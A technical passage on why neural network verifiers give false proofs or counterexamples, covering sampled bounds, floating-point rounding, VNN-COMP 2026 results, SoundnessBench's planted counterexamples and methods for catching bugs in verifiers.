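f(x) = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ − 50).

The neuron's z value ranges from −150 to 50. The sum of 100 random inputs has a standard deviation of about 5.8, so the probability that it exceeds 50, making z positive, is below 10⁻¹⁷. A sample of 100,000 input vectors would typically give a range for z of about −75 to −25. With these limits, the verifier would treat the neuron as inactive, compute a constant margin of 1 and report a proof. The proof would be wrong, because the margin is −4 when every input equals 1.

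PGD would probably not catch the mistake, because the margin is flat wherever the neuron is inactive. But with the proven limits l = −150 and u = 50, the linear bound is lowest where every input equals 1, and running the network there gives a counterexample to the requirement.

If the sampled range still contains zero, the error may be temporary. The upper line is too low in places, but once the verifier splits the neuron, it uses the exact output, z or zero, instead of the line. If the sampled range makes an unstable neuron look stable, as in the example, the verifier never splits it, so the error remains.

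PT-LiRPA, which Marzari and co-authors introduced in 2025, uses sampled ranges in bound propagation and offers a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. For example, suppose a single neuron's upper limit is set to the highest of n randomly sampled values. The chance that more than a share p of the allowed inputs exceed that limit is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With 4,603 samples and p = 0.1%, that is 1%, so the user can be 99% confident that at most one input in 1,000 exceeds the limit.

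A new random input falls outside a given sampled limit with probability at most 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the most extreme. A network with 1,000 unstable neurons has 2,000 limits, so the new input falls outside at least one of them with probability at most 2,000/(n + 1), or about 2% for 100,000 samples. If it stays within all of them, every line in the relaxation is valid at that input, and so is the final bound. If that bound is positive, a random input therefore violates the requirement with probability at most 2%.

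Branch and bound adds to the risk of error if the verifier draws new samples in each subproblem. With 1,000 subproblems and a 1% risk of error in each, the verifier would make about ten errors on average. Keeping the total risk at 1% would require limiting the risk to 0.001% per subproblem.

Even a valid guarantee of this type only limits how common violations are. In the 100-input example, fewer than one allowed input in 10¹⁷ violates the requirement, so the guarantee would hold even though the network violates the requirement. Such a guarantee may be enough for random sensor noise, provided the noise has the same distribution as the samples. It gives little protection against an attacker, who picks the input deliberately.

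Other verifiers offer similar guarantees in a separate mode. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list such a mode in NNV, which handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on the same ranking argument.

A verifier can use sampled ranges soundly if it treats them as guesses and also checks the values outside them. For example, it can split a neuron at the sampled upper limit û and use z ≤ û as a bound in one part. For the other part, where z > û, it must either prove the property or show that the part is empty. In the 100-input example, the counterexample is in the part where z > û.

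### SobolBox and its "unsat" answers

SobolBox searches for the most extreme outputs, then checks whether any output between them would violate the requirement. If none would, it answers "unsat", the competition's term for a requirement that holds. This answer can be wrong because the true range may be wider than the sampled one. SobolBox's developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

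In the regular track of the 2026 competition, SobolBox received credit for 204 "unsat" answers. They included 115 of the 139 proven requirements on the aircraft networks and all 59 on a benchmark with four inputs. With so few inputs, samples can cover the set fairly well.

On an image-generation benchmark with 21 questions, SobolBox was credited with nine proofs and ten counterexamples and penalized for its other two answers. The best tools found 12 counterexamples, so SobolBox was probably penalized on two violated requirements, where it either claimed a proof or submitted an invalid counterexample. Those tools proved only eight requirements each, so SobolBox's ninth "proof" may have counted as correct only because nobody could refute it.

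Under the scoring rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so an unsound "unsat" gains points on average if its chance of being refuted is below one in 16.

### False counterexamples

An attack can also return an input that only appears to violate the requirement, often because of rounding. Computers often store network inputs as 32-bit numbers, and the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the upper limit for a pixel is 0.1, an attack that moves the pixel to its limit may store a value just outside the allowed range. PGD puts many inputs on the boundary, so this can happen often. Rounding each value towards the inside of its allowed range and running the network again fixes the problem.

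Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being checked. Suppose the margin is 1.00005 − x, for x between 0 and 1. It never drops below 0.00005, so the requirement holds. But if the organisers tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the input, x = 1.0001 counts as a counterexample, with a margin of −0.00005. One tool could then prove the requirement and another refute it, and both would be correct under the rules.

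For 2026 the organisers therefore checked inputs against the original limits with no tolerance. They ran the network on each submitted input in a fixed environment, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor, and ignored any output values the tool had supplied. They then classified the result:

| Submitted input | Output in the fixed environment | Result | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
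| Within the limits | Violates the requirement exactly | Full points | Yes |
| Within the limits | Violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | Full points | No |
| Outside the limits, or no violation even with the tolerance | – | 150-point penalty | No |

The middle class exists because the tool and the fixed environment may round differently. A real counterexample very close to the boundary could have a margin of −0.00001 in one and 0.00001 in the other. Two tools can still earn points for contradictory answers in such a case, but the tool with the proof no longer loses 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds, so its results on borderline inputs are reproducible but not necessarily mathematically correct.

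The organisers recorded 1,135 penalties in the regular track. Agate received 955 of them, largely because of the bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on a benchmark about classifying sentences. NeuralSAT answered 963 questions correctly there, but its 86 penalties brought its total down to −3,270 points.

The published counts do not separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so one possible explanation is that some of its counterexamples failed the exact check but would have passed under the old input tolerance.

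### Rounding errors in proofs

Rounding can also affect the calculations behind a dual bound. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warns that a linear programming solver may wrongly classify a set of constraints as impossible to satisfy. If those constraints describe a subproblem that contains a counterexample, the verifier will discard the subproblem and may report a false proof.

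A common protection is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact result. This still may not cover what the deployed network computes. Continental (2026), a car-parts manufacturer, gives an example in slides on verification. In 64-bit arithmetic, whole numbers above 2⁵³ are two apart, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

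| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed network adds in the first, the network's result lies outside the verifier's interval. CPUs and GPUs may add in different orders.

The result can also depend on floating-point precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A malicious designer could use this expression as a switch in a network, so that the network behaves safely when a verifier analyses it in 64 bits but unsafely on a 32-bit device. Running samples on the device could reveal the difference.

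In networks without such tricks, the differences are usually tiny and matter mainly when a dual bound is barely above zero. Continental describes an algorithm that accounts for the order of operations, implemented in two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic.

PyRAT's developers also claim that it is sound under rounding. They made this claim without restriction in their 2025 competition entry, and PyRAT ran on a CPU that year. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs, but PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results.

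### How a successful attack hides a faulty proof

If an early attack succeeds, the proof stage never runs, so a bug that could have produced a false proof of the same requirement goes unnoticed. That bug can still cause a wrong answer on another question, where the attack fails and the user has only the proof to rely on.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple's PGD stage found 33 violations, and no tool found more. If those 33 were the same for every tool, a verifier could have run the same attack, declared every remaining requirement proven without calculating anything, and received credit for all 200 questions. alpha-beta-CROWN settled 160.

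Switching off the attack during testing helps because even questions with easy counterexamples then reach the proof stage and test it. The tester needs access to the tool's settings and a set of questions with known counterexamples.

False proofs are also hard to detect on the vision-transformer benchmark, which leaves out requirements that PGD could refute. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs of every requirement in the benchmark, and the organisers later traced unsound results to its use of an external solver. In 2026 ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a violation. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it proved only 35 requirements on CIFAR-100, compared with alpha-beta-CROWN's 127, so the result deserves an independent check. The benchmark can't provide one, as its designers warn. Because the competition scales each tool's score to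 the best result, ACT's result also reduced alpha-beta-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

A better test needs counterexamples that the tester knows about but the attack misses. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to contain such counterexamples. For each test question, they choose a random input, a correct label, a wrong label and a planted perturbation. The size of every coordinate of the perturbation is 98% to 100% of the permitted ε, so the planted input lies close to a corner of the box.

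The training loss has two parts. The first makes the network give the planted input the wrong label:

max(0, score of correct label − score of wrong label + 0.01).

It falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. The researchers cap the lead because a larger one makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find and interferes with the rest of the training. The second part is adversarial training, in which PGD looks for other perturbations that cause a wrong label and the network is trained to classify those inputs correctly.

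The two aims conflict because the network has to be wrong at one point and right all around it. Correcting the network's output on the latest perturbation often made it fail on earlier ones again, so the researchers kept the perturbations from the last 300 rounds of training and trained on all of them.

An ablation on four network settings shows that both measures help keep planted counterexamples hidden. Without the capped loss, at most 1.2 of ten stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it. When the researchers kept the perturbations from only one or ten rounds, none stayed hidden.

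After training, the researchers attacked each network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps. They kept only the planted counterexamples that neither attack found, which were 206 of the 260. The benchmark has 26 small networks with nine architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. On the two networks where the researchers measured it, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, while ε was 0.2 or 0.5. The benchmark also includes 260 questions without planted counterexamples, so a developer can't assume that every requirement is false.

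Zhou and colleagues then ran several verifiers for up to 100 seconds per question. Converting their percentages into counts gives the following numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, phase splits | 10 | average pooling |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, input splits | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, phase splits | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, input splits | 4 | average pooling |
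| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not process the vision transformers, so their clean results cover fewer questions.

The errors in alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the bound propagation library they share, auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its mean. The library always treated the distance from the start of one block to the start of the next as equal to the block's width. When blocks overlapped, it computed bounds for a different function without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how the tool works with Gurobi, but nobody has established the cause.

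On the questions without planted counterexamples, alpha-beta-CROWN reported 70 to 75% of the requirements for average-pooling networks as proved, while PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none. In an ordinary comparison, the bug would have looked like a large advantage for alpha-beta-CROWN.

The researchers also deliberately put bugs into alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the input box and all neuron limits towards their values at the original input, much as sampled ranges do. The verifiers produced their first false proof only when the limits had shrunk by 26 to 50%, depending on the network. The planted inputs lie within 2% of the edge of the box, so a much smaller reduction would exclude them. But the verifier still has to finish a proof for the remaining inputs within 100 seconds, which is difficult on these networks.

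Another bug discarded random subproblems in each round. The first false proof appeared when it dropped 38 to 45% of them. Each split creates two subproblems, so if the verifier drops half of them, the number of open subproblems stops growing on average, even if the bounds settle none. The test therefore detected the bug only when discarding alone was almost enough to end the search. These results mean that SoundnessBench can detect gross errors on such networks, but a verifier that loses one subproblem in ten could easily pass.

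The 2026 competition included a new version with 60 questions on two networks, proposed by the alpha-beta-CROWN team. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Violations found | Proven | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

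SuperSimple's plain PGD, a basic attack, still found no counterexamples, but alpha-beta-CROWN found 45. It had found very few in the 2024 tests, but the networks differ and the tool has changed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Once a tool finds the planted counterexamples, they can no longer be used to test its proofs. Zhou and colleagues suggest training new networks against the stronger attack whenever this happens.

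CORA's lack of penalties is also weak evidence that its proofs are sound, because it left 46 of the 60 questions undecided. Alpha-beta-CROWN's single penalty reduced its score on this benchmark from 590 points to 440, dropping it from first place to below Vibecheck, which scored 530. The published table doesn't show whether that penalty, or any of NeuralSAT's eight, was for a false proof.

### Comparing runs with computed bounds

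Samples can expose a faulty bound even if the requirement is true. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds, a method that Ladner and colleagues credit to Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui. If a neuron's bounds are −1.5 and 1.5 but a run gives z = 1.8, either the bounds are wrong or the verifier has misread the network. The search for the error can start at the first layer where a value falls outside its bounds.

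This test doesn't need a planted counterexample, and it can check two limits per neuron. In the two-input network from earlier, the second neuron's z value is x₁ + x₂, which ranges from −2 to 2. If a bug narrowed its limits to −1.5 and 1.5, about 6% of random inputs would break them, so 100 samples would almost certainly reveal the error. The test might also have caught the average-pooling bug, if the wrong bounds excluded values that ordinary inputs produce.

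Random samples are much less effective with many inputs. In the 100-input example, a faulty upper limit of 20 would pass every practical random test, because z hardly ever exceeds −25 on random inputs. An attack that maximizes z would expose the fault immediately, because the gradient of z is the same everywhere and following it leads to the input where z = 50. A tester can run PGD on individual neurons just as a verifier runs it on the margin.

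The samples must belong to the subproblem whose bounds they test. If a subproblem requires a neuron to be active, the subproblem's bounds need not hold for inputs where that neuron is inactive, and using such inputs would cause false alarms. Comparing the samples with the bounds also requires a small tolerance for rounding error.

Passing the comparison does not prove that the bounds are correct. ACT received ten penalties in 2026, seven of them on a benchmark about distorted digits. That benchmark had eight violations and ACT found one, so the penalties there seem to be for the other seven violations. If ACT was penalized for false proofs, the comparison did not prevent them.

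Some researchers try to prove the bounding rules correct instead of testing them. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which checks rules written in the ConstraintFlow language. It runs the check on a symbolic network that represents all networks up to a chosen size. If the check fails, ProveSound returns values a developer can use to build a network that breaks the rule. The proof applies only to the rule as written, so a programmer can still introduce an error when translating the rule into fast code for a graphics processor.

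A verifier could also publish, with each answer, a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, comparing verifiers remains one of the main checks. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes what to do when one verifier reports a proof and another reports a counterexample. The tester runs the network on the counterexample. If the result violates the requirement, the verifier that reported the proof is faulty. Otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample is faulty. DelBugV then shrinks the network while preserving the error, which makes the bug easier to find. But if both verifiers share a faulty library, as alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT did, they may report the same false proof.
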